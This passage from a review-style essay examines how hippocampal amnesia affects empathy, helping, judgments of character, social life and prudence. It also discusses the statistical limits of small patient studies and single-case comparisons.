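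Even a high N would not prove that someone was acting on principle, since a person can follow a norm because breaking it feels awful. Researchers could better test for principle by checking whether patients treat similar cases alike and can say which differences matter. They could give patients the same kind of dilemma weeks apart, with different characters and settings. Patients who had forgotten their first answers could not be consistent just by repeating them. People with profound amnesia may well be able to hold such principles. According to the review by McCormick and colleagues, the neuroscientist Suzanne Corkin described H.M. as having high moral standards in his own conduct, but researchers never thoroughly tested how he made moral decisions.

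## Does hippocampal damage reduce empathy and willingness to help?

Suzanne Corkin described H.M. as altruistic and as having high moral standards. When she asked him about the surgeon who had operated on him, H.M. said he was glad that what the surgeon learned had helped other people too, according to the review by McCormick and colleagues. However, in *Empathy in Hippocampal Amnesia*, Beadle, Tranel and colleagues (2013) mention that some other patients' relatives had noticed the patients were worse at understanding other people's feelings and at showing compassion or offering help.

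Psychologists use the word empathy both for inferring what someone thinks or feels and for feeling with them. A con artist can work out what someone is thinking without caring about them, and a person can feel sorry for a neighbour without helping. Amnesia seems to affect inference, feeling and helping differently.

### Inferring what other people think

Theory of mind is the ability to infer other people's thoughts and feelings. It uses many of the same brain regions as remembering one's own life, including parts of the medial temporal lobe, according to *Individualized Theory of Mind (iToM)*. In 2007 Randy Buckner and Daniel Carroll proposed that people use a single process to project themselves into their past, their future and other people's minds. If so, people who cannot remember past experiences should also have trouble with theory of mind.

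K.C. performed normally on tests of theory of mind, which is evidence against this. Shayna Rosenbaum and colleagues reported the results the same year, and Davidson, Drouin and colleagues (2012) summarise them in *Memory as Social Glue*. K.C. could not recall ever having been embarrassed or deceived, so he must have relied on general knowledge of how people think.

*Social cognition in a case of amnesia with neurodevelopmental mechanisms* describes a man, ML, who scored normally or only slightly below normal on several standard tests. But unlike the comparison groups, he did not mention any inner states when describing an animation of moving geometric shapes, which people tend to describe as characters with aims and feelings. ML may be able to infer thoughts when asked about them in a test but be less inclined to look for them unprompted.

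Rabin, Carson and colleagues (2013) point out in *Imagining Other People's Experiences in a Person with Impaired Episodic Memory* that standard tests also involve strangers or fictional characters. The test supplies most of the facts a person needs, but understanding a sister or an old friend requires knowing what has happened to them lately. Davidson and colleagues give the example of a patient who asks how a friend's father is and has to be reminded that the father died last year. The patient presumably understands grief but doesn't know that his friend is grieving.

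Two other findings suggest that patients have more difficulty with people they know. In a brain-imaging study that Beadle and colleagues cite, healthy people used the hippocampus more when imagining the thoughts of someone familiar than those of a stranger. The families in Iowa also said that patients had trouble telling what their relatives were thinking and feeling. Neither finding shows whether the patients reason badly about people they know or just lack up-to-date facts about them. Researchers could find out by giving patients the relevant facts before testing them.

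### Feeling with other people

Beadle and colleagues gave four questionnaires to a woman and two men with hippocampal damage caused by a lack of oxygen, and to three healthy people matched to them for age, sex and education. One questionnaire measured perspective taking (how often people try to see things from someone else's point of view) and compassion on separate scales from 0 to 28. The table also includes average scores from an earlier study of older adults.

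| | Three patients | Three healthy people | Older adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective taking | 14.7 | 22.0 | 17.7 |
| Compassion | 20.3 | 23.0 | 20.8 |

The patients scored lower than the matched group on both scales, but only the difference in perspective taking was significant. That result is less secure than it looks, because Beadle and colleagues calculated its significance with an approximation that works better for larger samples. If the two groups were alike, all three patients would score below all three healthy people by chance one time in 20, and above them equally often, so an exact two-sided test gives a p value of 0.10.

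The three healthy participants were also unusually empathic, which explains most of the gap between the groups on a questionnaire about sharing other people's emotions. They scored 1.4 to 2.9 standard deviations above published norms for young adults, while the patients scored 0.3 to 0.4 below.

Questionnaires are an awkward way to study people with amnesia. One item asks whether people usually try to put themselves in someone's shoes when they are upset with that person, which is hard to answer without remembering any quarrels. K.C. and D.B. could describe their own characters without such memories, so these patients may have been able to as well, but their self-image could be out of date. Two patients answered again at least six months later, mostly with similar results, though one man's perspective-taking score rose from 17 to 21, the same as his healthy counterpart's.

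Relatives also rated these two patients. The woman's relative gave her 7 for perspective taking, far below the 16 she gave herself, and rated her compassion slightly lower than she did. But the man's relative gave him 25 for compassion, higher than the 19 he gave himself and higher than any healthy person's self-rating. The healthy people's relatives were not asked for ratings, so it is unclear how a relative would normally answer.

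### Sadness without extra sympathy

The same two patients then listened to two recordings of actors. In the neutral one, a man talks about his morning. In the sad one, a man describing a card game reveals that it is the anniversary of his son's death. Before and after each recording, the patients rated how sympathetic and compassionate they felt on a scale from 1 to 5. The sad recording raised two healthy listeners' ratings by 1 and 2 points more than the neutral one did. The two recordings had the same effect on each patient's ratings.

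The patients did respond emotionally to the sad recording. Their sadness ratings rose by 1 point, compared with 1 point and half a point for the healthy listeners, and their cheerfulness fell by more than the healthy listeners' did. They seem to have become sad without feeling more sympathy for the bereaved man, or at least without reporting it. Beadle and colleagues suggest that people may need the hippocampus for social emotions such as empathy but not for basic ones such as sadness. Two patients are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. The researchers also reported only changes in the ratings, and a patient who felt very sympathetic beforehand would have had little room to increase.

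In another session, the patients read notes that supposedly came from their opponents in a money game. One opponent had just learned of a potentially fatal skin cancer, and the other had run some errands and been followed by a car. After reading each note, the patients decided how to split $10 with its writer, who had to accept whatever they offered.

| Amount given | Neutral note | Cancer note |
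|---|---|---|
| Woman with amnesia | $4 | $4 |
| Man with amnesia | $6 | $6 |
| Seven healthy people, on average | $4.14 | $5.71 |

The patients gave no extra money to the opponent with cancer, but overall they gave about as much as the healthy people, an average of $5 per game compared with about $4.93. The healthy people gave an average of $1.57 more in response to the cancer note, but their responses varied widely (standard deviation $1.62), so someone who gave the same amount both times would not be very unusual.

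Unlike the recording, the cancer note did not make either patient sadder. A voice may be more moving than writing, or the patients may have forgotten what they read. When the Boston group kept patients' shopping lists on the screen during choices about money, the patients responded to the lists much as healthy people did. Letting patients reread the note while they decide how much to give would show whether they also respond to it much as healthy people do.

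### Imagining oneself helping

Brendan Gaesser and Daniel Schacter reported in 2014 that healthy young adults were more willing to help a stranger in need after vividly imagining themselves doing so. Listing ways to help did not have this effect. In later experiments, setting the imagined scene in a familiar place made it seem more detailed and further increased willingness to help.

Sawczak, McAndrews and colleagues (2019), in *Episodic simulation and empathy in older adults and patients*, tested whether people who imagine poorly benefit less from imagining themselves helping someone. Participants read eight one-sentence stories about people in need. After four of the stories, they spent a minute imagining themselves helping and then described the scene. After the other four, they listed words beginning with a given letter. They later rated, from 1 to 7, how willing they would be to help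 each person.

The first experiment compared 28 young adults with 34 people aged 65 to 81. The second compared 16 people who had had epilepsy surgery with 16 healthy people of similar age. The surgeons had removed the hippocampus, the amygdala and some nearby cortex from only one side of the brain.

| Average willingness to help | After listing words | After imagining helping |
|---|---|---|
| Young adults | 4.40 | 5.21 |
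| Older adults | 5.29 | 5.78 |
| Healthy people matched to the patients | 4.67 | 5.76 |
| Surgery patients | 5.22 | 5.42 |

Imagining made every group except the surgery patients significantly more willing to help. The difference between the patients and their comparison group was only just significant (p = 0.049). Compassion also rose in the matched healthy group but not in the patients.

After listing words, the patients were if anything slightly more willing to help than the matched healthy people, and the two groups did not differ significantly overall. The patients' high starting point doesn't fully explain why imagining had so little effect on them, because the older adults started slightly higher and still became more willing.

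The older adults' results are also evidence against a simple link between detailed imagining and helping. Older adults gave about a third fewer details of the imagined scenes than young adults did, but their willingness to help rose by a similar amount. In both experiments, the number of details did not predict willingness, but participants' ratings of vividness did. These ratings statistically accounted for the whole effect of imagining. However, people who are keen to help may also be inclined to call the scene vivid, so the ratings do not prove that vividness made them more willing.

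The patients reported fairly vivid images even for stories they had not been told to imagine. Sawczak and colleagues suggest that the patients may imagine so poorly that they cannot tell when an image lacks detail. Alternatively, they suggest, the patients may react more emotionally to the stories, so that someone's plight comes vividly to mind without prompting. The second explanation would fit the London patients' high emotional arousal during moral dilemmas, and it would mean that imagining only raised healthy people's responses to the level the patients reached without prompting.

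Forgetting could also have weakened the effect. Participants gave their ratings after every four stories, and by then a patient might have forgotten the scene they had imagined. The surgery patients still had one hippocampus, so their results are weak evidence about severe amnesia, and the loss of an amygdala may have affected their emotions. All participants rated hypothetical help, which they could promise without having to give it.

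### Changing one's mind about someone

People's willingness to help someone often depends on what they think of that person. In *Detestable or marvelous?* (2010), participants judged the character of unfamiliar people before and after learning that they had done something good, bad or neutral. Patients with hippocampal damage showed unusually large changes in their opinions of wrongdoers. The comparison group also had brain damage, although McCormick and colleagues describe it as healthy in their review.

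According to *The role of the hippocampus in flexible cognition and social behavior*, hippocampal patients' opinions of people became more extreme after they read about a single act, with ratings of either very good or very bad. The review's explanation is that patients give the act too much weight because they cannot combine it with other information about the person.

Everyday judgments of character depend on remembering how someone has behaved, which sacrificial dilemmas hardly require. The submarine scenario, for example, contains all the facts about the wounded man that a participant needs. In everyday life, a patient who remembers a friend's one insult but not their nine kindnesses may think the friendship is over. Forgetting can also make a patient too trusting, for example if a friend has just been charming and the patient has forgotten an unpaid loan. In healthy people, FeldmanHall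 and colleagues found that hippocampal activity fell during decisions about whom to interact with again, and that a larger fall was associated with returning to generous people and avoiding selfish ones.

However, forgetting a long record cannot explain the experiment's result, because the people were strangers to all the participants. Healthy participants may have remembered their first rating and been reluctant to stray far from it, whereas patients who had forgotten theirs could start afresh. The patients may also have reacted more strongly to what they read. Showing participants their first ratings would separate these explanations.

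The patients' large changes of opinion would be surprising if they were generally indifferent to other people. Beadle's two patients reported no extra sympathy when something terrible happened to someone, but the patients in this experiment responded strongly to what someone had done. Such patients may find it easier to react to a good or bad act than to imagine someone's suffering, although the use of different measures could also explain the difference.

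### Friends and family

Davidson and colleagues studied the social lives of K.C., D.A. and H.C. They questioned K.C.'s mother and D.A.'s wife to avoid relying on the men's memories. H.C. answered for herself, and her mother and fiancé gave similar answers.

Neither K.C. nor D.A. had visited neighbours, volunteered or attended religious or social groups in the past year, although both went to weekly activities for people with brain injuries. Healthy men of their age usually did far more. K.C. had made no close friends in the three decades since his accident, and D.A. had made one in the two decades since his illness. Healthy men had made an average of about five over three decades and about three over two decades. About four in five of the patients' close relationships were with immediate family, compared with half of the healthy men's.

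This study does not establish that people with amnesia have smaller social networks, though other researchers have cited it as evidence that they do. K.C. had five close relationships and D.A. had six. The healthy men averaged 9.7, but their totals ranged from two to 22, so the differences were not significant. The test was also very weak, because even a man with no close relationships would not have been significantly below average by Davidson and colleagues' method. The study gives good evidence that the two men took part in fewer social activities, but little evidence about whether amnesia reduced the number of their close relationships.

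H.C. had seven close relationships, about average for healthy women her age, and was engaged to be married. Her friends and family had never known her without memory problems, and she had attended an ordinary school where she could meet people. Davidson and colleagues also mention Angie, a woman with dense amnesia who formed several close relationships after her injury and remarried. People with severe memory loss can therefore form close bonds, though the memory loss probably makes this harder.

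The relatives of the five London patients described broader changes. McCormick and colleagues asked them to rate the men's behaviour before and after the illness on seven-point scales. On average, the men had become more easily overwhelmed (by 2.4 points) and more dependent (by 2.0). They had also become more withdrawn and had less stamina and initiative (by 1.8 each). In another study, relatives of patients with ventromedial damage reported a larger increase in irritability and inappropriate emotion, but those patients had not become nearly as easily overwhelmed.

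Insensitivity to others was not among the London men's five largest changes, but the change did not differ significantly from that in ventromedial patients. McCormick and colleagues take this as a sign that hippocampal damage may also make people less sensitive. The evidence is weak because the two groups had only five and seven patients. It also depends on relatives' memories of what the men used to be like, and a serious illness with seizures could make anyone more dependent and withdrawn.

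### Less concern, or fewer chances to show it?

A person with amnesia can care about a friend and still neglect them. Visiting a friend in hospital requires remembering that the friend is ill, planning the visit and setting out on the right day. McCormick and colleagues similarly suggest that their patients' lack of initiative might come from forgetting what they had meant to do. People who rarely leave home also meet fewer people who need help. A relative could mistake the resulting lack of help for indifference.

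When researchers showed patients directly that someone needed help, the patients did not seem uncaring. Beadle's two patients gave away as much money as healthy people did, and Sawczak's surgery patients were as willing to help as their comparison group. D.A. kept his humour and warmth after his illness, and he values his wife, children and friends. Lost opportunities therefore explain at least part of the change that families see.

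Forgetting cannot fully explain why the sympathy of Beadle's patients did not increase, because they heard about a son's death and read about someone's cancer only moments before giving their ratings. If larger studies confirm this result, hippocampal damage may leave people with ordinary goodwill but make it less responsive to a particular person's troubles. A relative who has had a terrible week might notice this more than a stranger would.

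Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking patients for kinds of help that place different demands on memory. They might ask patients to help with a task in the same room, then to phone a lonely person three days later, with a reminder for half of them. If patients helped in the room but called only when reminded, their problem would be with memory rather than concern. The reminder would be easy to provide. H.C., for example, already organises her social life with her smartphone.

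## What can be concluded from so few patients?

Beadle and colleagues drew their conclusions about empathy from three patients, and McCormick and colleagues tested five men on moral dilemmas. With groups this small, researchers can settle some questions about memory and choice but not others.

A single patient can refute the claim that people need episodic memory for a particular ability. For example, K.C.'s choices show that normal discounting does not require episodic memory. If it did, his choices should have been far from normal, and even a small study would probably have detected the difference.

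K.C.'s result is much weaker evidence that losing episodic memory makes no difference on average. Nobody tested him before his accident, so he might have been unusually patient then and become less patient afterwards, and his scores could still look ordinary.

### How large a difference could the studies detect?

Statistical power is the chance that a study will find a significant difference if a real difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. They often express the difference as d, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups.

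Patt, Hunsberger and colleagues, in *The Hippocampus Contributes to Temporal Discounting*, calculated that with seven patients and 16 healthy people, they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the groups only if it was at least 1.3 standard deviations (d = 1.3). In the later study of gains and losses, which had six patients and 14 healthy people, Patt and colleagues calculated a minimum of 1.26. A difference that large would put the average patient below (or above) about 90% of healthy people, and would equal 19 or 20 points on an IQ scale.

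Studies of this size usually miss smaller differences. The table gives the approximate power of a comparison between seven patients and 16 healthy people.

| True difference (d) | Equivalent in IQ points | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 7 | 15% |
| 0.8 | 12 | 39% |
| 1.0 | 15 | 56% |
| 1.3 | 20 | About 80% |

The effect size in the first row matches the average effect of imagining the future on healthy people's patience. If amnesia changed people's patience by the same amount, a study this size would miss it about 85% of the time. Testing more healthy people would help only a little, because most of the uncertainty comes from having so few patients. Even with a thousand healthy people, a study with seven patients would have 80% power only for effects of about d = 1.1 or larger.

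The figure of 1.26 is also optimistic because it applies to a one-sided test, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. Patt and colleagues reported two-sided tests, for which the figure would be about 1.45.

The researchers considered their samples adequate because earlier studies, mostly of rats, had found effect sizes between 1.0 and 2.1. But small studies tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. With seven patients and 16 healthy people, a difference is significant only if the observed effect size (d) is above about 0.94, so a real difference half that size can reach significance only if the study overestimates it at least twofold. The patients' unexpected caution about losses may be an example. The observed d was 1.1, barely above the 1.03 needed with six patients and 14 healthy people, so the real difference could be much smaller.

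### Comparing one patient with a healthy group

Neuropsychologists often compare each patient separately with a small healthy group. They commonly use a test that John Crawford and David Howell popularised in 1998:

t = (x − m) / (s√((n + 1)/n))

Here x is the patient's score, m is the healthy group's average, s is its standard deviation and n is the number of healthy people. The square root allows for uncertainty about the true healthy average. A small group also gives only a rough estimate of how much healthy people vary, so t must be larger to count as significant.

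In the London study of moral dilemmas, the 11 healthy men accepted an average of 65.0% of the high-conflict sacrifices, with a standard deviation of 18.6. The denominator of the formula is therefore 18.6 × √(12/11), or about 19.4. With 11 healthy people, a two-sided test requires a t at least 2.23 from zero. To count as abnormally reluctant, a patient would have to score about 43 points below the average, accepting less than about 22% of the sacrifices, or no more than two of the 13.

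A man who accepted 33.8% of the sacrifices, the patients' average, would have a t of −1.6 and be classed as normal. The formula implies that about 7% of healthy men would accept fewer than he did. The group comparison was significant because averaging five patients cancels out much of the variation between individuals.

The test would even classify these patients' hippocampi as normal. According to McCormick and colleagues, the smallest left hippocampus among the five men had a volume of 2,506 cubic millimetres, compared with a healthy average of 3,191. Healthy volumes varied so much that a left hippocampus would have to be below 2,400 to count as abnormally small.

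Adding healthy people does little to solve this problem. Rittmo and McIntosh, in *The R package singcar*, give the example of a patient whose expected score is two standard deviations below average. With 16 healthy people, a one-sided test has a 58% chance of detecting the deficit, and with an unlimited number the chance would still be only about 64%. The chance rises so little because testing more healthy people gives a better estimate of the normal range but doesn't narrow it.

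Testing the patient more than once can increase the test's statistical power, according to the simulations in *Maximising the power of comparing single cases* (2007), because a single session may fall on an unusually good or bad day.

The same approach can show how ordinary a patient's score is. K.C.'s score for discounting $100 was 0.02 standard deviations above the average of 20 healthy people. From a sample that size, we can estimate that 34% to 68% of healthy people would discount more steeply than he did. This range is more informative than saying that he did not differ significantly from the healthy group.

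Researchers who claim a dissociation should also test whether the gap between a patient's two scores is unusual. K.C. scored 2.68 standard deviations below average for imagining the future and about average for discounting, a gap of 2.70. If the two scores are unrelated in healthy people, the gap between them has a standard deviation of about 1.4, and K.C.'s gap is only 1.9 times that. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, his gap is 2.7 times the standard deviation, which is much rarer. The argument that discounting does not require episodic memory doesn't depend on this test, because severe memory loss with normal discounting is enough to support it.

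### What a non-significant result leaves open

A non-significant result can mean that two groups are alike or that the study was too small to show whether they differ. A confidence interval helps distinguish these possibilities by giving the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data.

In Patt and colleagues' study of gains and losses, the sign effect, or the gap between how people discount gains and losses, was about $20 in the patients and $13 in the healthy people. The $7 difference had a standard error of about $10, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −$14 to +$28. The patients' sign effect could therefore be up to $14 smaller than the healthy people's. Since the healthy people's effect was $13, this comparison does not rule out that amnesia eliminates it.

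The patients' own results are stronger evidence. Their sign effect of $20 had a 95% confidence interval of about $3 to $37, which excludes zero. So people with hippocampal amnesia can show a sign effect, but whether amnesia changes its size remains uncertain.

Researchers can use an equivalence test to show that a difference is too small to matter. They choose the largest difference they would consider negligible, then check whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. This requires the 90% confidence interval to lie within the chosen limits. For the sign effect, the interval for the difference between the groups runs from about −$10 to +$24. The groups would not count as equivalent with a sensible limit of $5. They would with a limit of $25, but that is nearly twice the whole effect in healthy people.

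A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The observed difference is between five and six times as probable if amnesia doesn't change the sign effect as it is if amnesia removes the healthy group's $13 effect entirely. If the alternative is that amnesia halves the effect, the ratio is only about two. The data are therefore fairly good evidence against a complete loss but can hardly distinguish a halved effect from a normal one. Researchers usually consider a range of possible effects instead of a single one, and the Bayes factor then depends on the range they choose.

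Confidence intervals are also useful for significant results. The London patients accepted sacrifices 31 percentage points less often than the healthy men. A standard calculation from the published averages gives a 95% interval of about 11 to 51 points, so the study is good evidence that the patients were more reluctant, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

### Partial and mixed brain damage

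Most of the patients still have some working hippocampal tissue. In McCormick's patients, the left hippocampus was about 17% smaller than in the healthy men and the right was about 12% smaller, but one man's right hippocampus was slightly larger than the healthy average. If such a patient performs a task normally, the remaining tissue may be responsible.

Total volume can also hide severe damage to one part of the hippocampus. *CA2/3-dependent stability of frontal mnemonic representations predict episodic deficits in human amnesia* (Miller, Hickling and colleagues, 2025) reports on 18 people with amnesia after a form of limbic encephalitis. Two parts of the hippocampus had shrunk, CA1 by 18% and CA2/3 by 41%. People with less CA2/3 tissue recalled fewer details of past events, but CA2/3 volume accounted for only 15% of the variation in recall. The analysis combined patients with healthy people,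 so part of this relationship may reflect the difference between the groups.

Damage outside the hippocampus also makes it hard to tell which region's damage changed the patients' choices. Only one of the six patients with scans in the photograph study had damage confined to the hippocampus. In others it extended to the amygdala, nearby cortex, the outer temporal lobe or the basal ganglia, a group of deep structures involved in learning from rewards. The hippocampus was the only region damaged in all six, but this implicates it only if all the patients' choices changed for the same reason. The group average would also shift if one patient waited longer because of damage to the insula and another because of damage to the basal ganglia.

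Scans of McCormick's patients showed no significant loss outside the hippocampus, but this result also comes from only five people. Their left amygdalae were slightly larger on average than the healthy men's, with a 95% interval from about 12% smaller to 27% larger. The study therefore could not rule out an amygdala loss as large as that in the right hippocampus.

Patients may also have found other ways to do a task. K.C. had lived with amnesia for three decades when Kwan and colleagues published their study of his choices about money. Jon seems to build imagined scenes laboriously from general knowledge. Unfamiliar tasks give patients less chance to use a strategy they have already developed, which may be partly why their choices were unusual when they had to wait for photographs but not when they considered hypothetical money.

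### Repeated use of the same patients

The studies from each centre are not fully independent. Judging by the published test scores, all six patients in the Boston study of gains and losses were also in the photograph study. Patt and colleagues reused these patients' earlier choices about gains, so the normal discounting reported in the two papers is a single finding. At least one of the men was also in the group's 2015 and 2016 discounting experiments.

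Testing the same people repeatedly gives a more accurate picture of them and makes it easier to compare tasks, but it does not show whether other people with amnesia would respond the same way. An unusual patient can also affect the results of several papers. P4, for example, whose memory was much better than the others', took part in the photograph study and the study of losses.

In the photograph study, Patt and colleagues retested three of the seven patients because they doubted that the first results were valid. Two had answered fewer than 60% of the check questions correctly in the photograph task. The third almost always chose the immediate money, even preferring $1 now to $100 the next day, although he had chosen differently in earlier studies. All three repeated the relevant session nine months to a year later, with extra help such as hearing the options read aloud. The researchers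 excluded, rather than retested, a healthy person who had failed the checks.

These decisions were reasonable because the study aimed to measure preferences, and a patient who has forgotten the instructions cannot express one. But the researchers treated the two groups differently, and they judged the third patient's answers implausible after seeing them. His second set of answers also made the patients' choices about money look more normal, as the researchers had predicted.

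Patt and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with the original data. The main result does not depend on the retests, since the patients still differed significantly from healthy people in the photograph task (p = 0.0096, compared with 0.016 after retesting) but not in the money task (p = 0.147, compared with 0.486). However, the patients' own response to longer waits for photographs was no longer significant (p = 0.078, compared with 0.032), so it is less certain that they took the wait into account at all.

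Researchers could reduce such doubts by recording their rules for retesting and exclusion before collecting data, a practice called preregistration. In one form of it, the Registered Report, reviewers assess the plan before the study begins, and the journal commits to publishing the results whatever they are. *Practical routes to preregistration* (Binney, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly half of the standard research articles the journal *Cortex* accepted in 2022 involved neuropsychological patients, but only one of the 62 Registered Reports it accepted from 2018 to 2022 did. Binney and colleagues acknowledge that research with rare patients often has to be flexible. A plan could allow for this, for example by offering one retest to any patient or healthy volunteer who fails the checks.

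### Why study individuals at all?

Some researchers think patients should be studied individually even when larger groups are available. *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders* notes that natural brain lesions are never exactly alike. A group average may therefore combine people with different problems and describe none of them. *Why the Single-N Design Should Be the Default in Affective Neuroscience* makes a similar argument about emotions, which vary from person to person, and recommends testing one or a few people extensively.

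This argument is strong in research on moral judgment, where a group average would have hidden the exceptional Boston patient with damage to both amygdalae. That patient's answers are one of the best clues to why the studies disagree.

Individual cases can also support general conclusions. *Person, Population, Mechanism* gives the example of the surgeon Paul Broca, who in 1861 described a man who could no longer speak fluently but still understood others. After the man died, Broca found damage in his left frontal lobe, and he later found similar damage in eight other patients who had been unable to speak. The nine cases were good evidence that the region mattered for speech, but they could not show how much speech such damage takes away on average.

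A single case can mislead if the patient was unusual before the injury or happened to do well on the day of testing. Rittmo and McIntosh recommend testing the same ability with several tasks, on more than one occasion. Researchers can also give the same tests to a series of patients and report each person's results, as Kwan did with six men. Nickels, Howard and Best (2012), in *On the use of Different Methodologies in Cognitive Neuropsychology*, warn that the choice of patients, including how similar they are, limits what such a series can show.

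### What pooled data could settle

The research centres could learn more by combining their data, if they used the same tasks and counted each patient only once. With 25 patients and 100 healthy people, they would have 80% power to detect a d of about 0.6. If the two groups' average discounting were almost identical, they could rule out an average difference of more than about 0.4 standard deviations in either direction. Detecting a d of 0.44 with the same power would require about 50 patients and 200 healthy people, which may not be feasible with such a rare condition.

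With pooled data, researchers could also test whether differences in patients' reluctance to sacrifice someone depend on the severity of the amnesia, the amount of hippocampal tissue lost or damage to the amygdala. These factors often occur together, so five or six patients are too few to separate their effects. A larger sample would not fix problems that the studies share, such as the possibility that patients may answer questions about hypothetical money from general knowledge.

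Miller and colleagues' study shows that researchers can assemble a fairly large group of patients with similar damage. Comparing 18 such patients with 18 healthy people would give 80% power to detect an effect of about d = 0.96, well below the 1.90 that McCormick and colleagues found for moral dilemmas. If the true effect is anywhere near 1.90, giving the same dilemmas to groups of this size should confirm it.

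## Is episodic memory necessary for prudence and concern for one's future self?

Larger samples would show more precisely how people with amnesia choose between sums of money, but waiting for a larger sum is only part of looking after one's future. We also call people prudent for planning ahead, caring what will happen to them in old age, or doing what they said they would do. Amnesia could impair one of these without affecting the others.

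### What counts as prudence

| Form of prudence | Example | Evidence from people with amnesia |
|---|---|---|
| Giving weight to later goods | Waiting a year for a larger sum | Many experiments, mostly with hypothetical money |
| Planning | Working out how to move house | Standard puzzles, which K.C. did well on, but few tests of plans for a patient's own life |
| Caring about one's future as one's own | Minding that one will be ill, and not just that somebody will | Interviews and questionnaires |
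| Keeping commitments | Phoning a friend on Thursday as promised | Mostly descriptions of daily life |

Giving weight to later rewards is different from caring about one's future self. A financial adviser weighs later rewards when investing a client's money without thinking about their own future, and someone who dreads a lonely old age may still make no plans for it. K.C.'s normal discounting shows that later rewards influenced his choices, but it does not show that he cared about his future self, since he might have chosen the same way for a neighbour.

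In 2012, the philosopher Carl Craver, who worked on several of the Toronto studies, proposed a way to test such claims. He used the name "episodic necessity hypothesis" for the idea that people need episodic memory to be selves or moral agents. Because this idea is too vague to test, Craver replaces it with narrower claims that episodic memory is necessary for a particular ability, then looks for patients who have the ability without the memory. If a patient refutes a claim, its defenders can amend it, for example to say that people need episodic memory to acquire the ability but not to keep it.

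The method works best when everyone agrees on what would count as having the ability. Such agreement is fairly easy to reach for discounting and much harder for caring about one's own future.

### Do people need episodic memory to understand time?

People can hardly care about their future unless they understand that they have one. Hoerl (1999), in *Memory, Amnesia, and the Past*, argued that a person with no episodic memories would lack an adequate concept of past and future. The argument runs roughly as follows:

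1. Someone who understands past and future knows that some things can be done only once, and that people have to live with the results.
2. Much of what people learn from experience concerns kinds of events that recur. A child who has been burned knows what fire will do next time, even after forgetting the accident.
3. Knowledge about recurring kinds of events cannot teach anyone that one particular event has changed things for good.
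4. People can acquire and keep that understanding only if they remember particular events that made such a difference.
5. A person with no episodic memories therefore lacks an adequate concept of past and future.

An experiment that the psychologist Édouard Claparède described in 1911 illustrates the second premise. He hid a pin between his fingers and pricked the hand of a woman with Korsakoff's syndrome. Minutes later she had forgotten the incident, but she pulled her hand away when he reached for it again. When he asked why, she said that people sometimes hide pins in their hands. She had learned to protect herself from a future harm, a minimal form of prudence, without thinking about the past.

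In Hoerl's argument, people need to remember only a few events to understand that many others took place. Hoerl accepts that H.M., who kept some memories from before his operation, understood what he had lost. The conclusion applies only to people who have lost every episodic memory, and Hoerl cites K.C., described in a 1988 paper, as a possible example.

K.C.'s own answers are the main evidence against the argument. In an interview that Craver and colleagues published, he said that people can change the future but not the past, and that a murderer cannot later undo the crime. When Rosenbaum asked why a future event does not stay in the future, K.C. replied, "Because time moves on." D.B. could also answer such questions.

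K.C. could also apply these ideas to his own life. He placed 15 personal events from 1960 to 1981 on a timeline and got ten in the right order. Four of the other five were events he did not know about, such as having his hair permed. But he placed events too close together and too close to the present, perhaps because he thought he was about ten years younger than he was.

Hoerl could reply that K.C. had only learned which sentences about time are true. Craver and colleagues raise a similar worry, noting that people blind from birth can use visual metaphors competently. But K.C. could work out what followed in cases the interviewer gave him, which is ordinarily good evidence that someone understands a concept.

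The fourth premise is the weakest. K.C. knew that his brother had once been alive and was now dead, so he knew about a particular, irreversible change without remembering the event. Hoerl argues that a person must already have the concept of the past to understand such a fact. That may be true, but K.C. could have acquired the concept before his accident and kept it. Hoerl denies that the concept can outlast the memories, but people keep most concepts long after forgetting how they learned them, and Hoerl gives no convincing reason why this one is different.

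McCormack (1999), in *Temporal Concepts and Episodic Memory*, also questioned whether severely amnesic patients really have no concept of the past. Hoerl had pointed out that some of them show little insight into their condition, but this is weak evidence that they lack the concept, because brain damage can impair insight in other ways.

A better test would measure patients' behavior, because Hoerl holds that people who understand time take special care over acts they cannot undo. Researchers could offer patients pairs of choices that are identical except that one can be reversed the next day. If patients with no episodic memory took longer over the irreversible choice, or asked more questions before making it, that would be strong evidence against Hoerl's argument. The experiments with money did not vary whether a choice was reversible.

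### What do patients say about their future?

Kwan quotes the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who described Jimmie G., a man with Korsakoff's syndrome, as having no past or future and being stuck in a meaningless moment. If amnesia generally had this effect, patients might live for immediate pleasure or believe they could do nothing about the future.

K.C. took a questionnaire that measures hedonism (living for pleasure in the present), fatalism, positive and negative feelings about the past, and orientation towards the future. According to Craver and colleagues, he scored in the lowest 1% for hedonism and only slightly higher for fatalism. His highest scores were for positive feelings about the past and orientation towards the future. D.G., D.A. and H.C. also had hedonism and fatalism scores that were low or below those of healthy people their age.

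These answers show how the patients see themselves, which may differ from how they live. In K.C.'s case the two seem to agree. Before the accident he was something of a daredevil who worked as a roadie for rock bands and sometimes acted rashly. Afterwards he was calm and quiet, but this may have been because he had little appetite for excitement rather than because he worried about the consequences.

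*Temporal Construal Effects Are Independent of Episodic Future Thought* (Rosenbaum, Halilova and colleagues, 2022) used a less direct measure. Healthy people tend to think about the near future in concrete terms and the distant future in abstract ones. For example, they may think of studying tomorrow as reading a textbook, but of studying next year as doing well at school. People also tend to be more confident about tasks that are further away.

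The researchers tested eight people with damage to the hippocampus or structures closely connected to it, 13 with ventromedial prefrontal damage and 57 healthy people. For each of 22 activities, participants chose between a concrete and an abstract description. Making a list, for example, could be described as "writing things down" or "getting organized." They also estimated how well they would do on 16 tasks compared with the other participants. They did everything twice, at least a week apart, once imagining that the events would happen tomorrow and once that they would happen in a year.

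| Average increase from tomorrow to next year | Healthy people | Hippocampal patients | Ventromedial patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract descriptions chosen, out of 22 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| Estimated percentile rank on the tasks | 4.8 | 5.9 | 5.2 |

All eight hippocampal patients showed both effects. If the delay had made no difference, the chance of all eight shifting in the expected direction on a given measure would have been at most one in 256. This is good evidence that people can distinguish the near future from the distant future even when they imagine both poorly.

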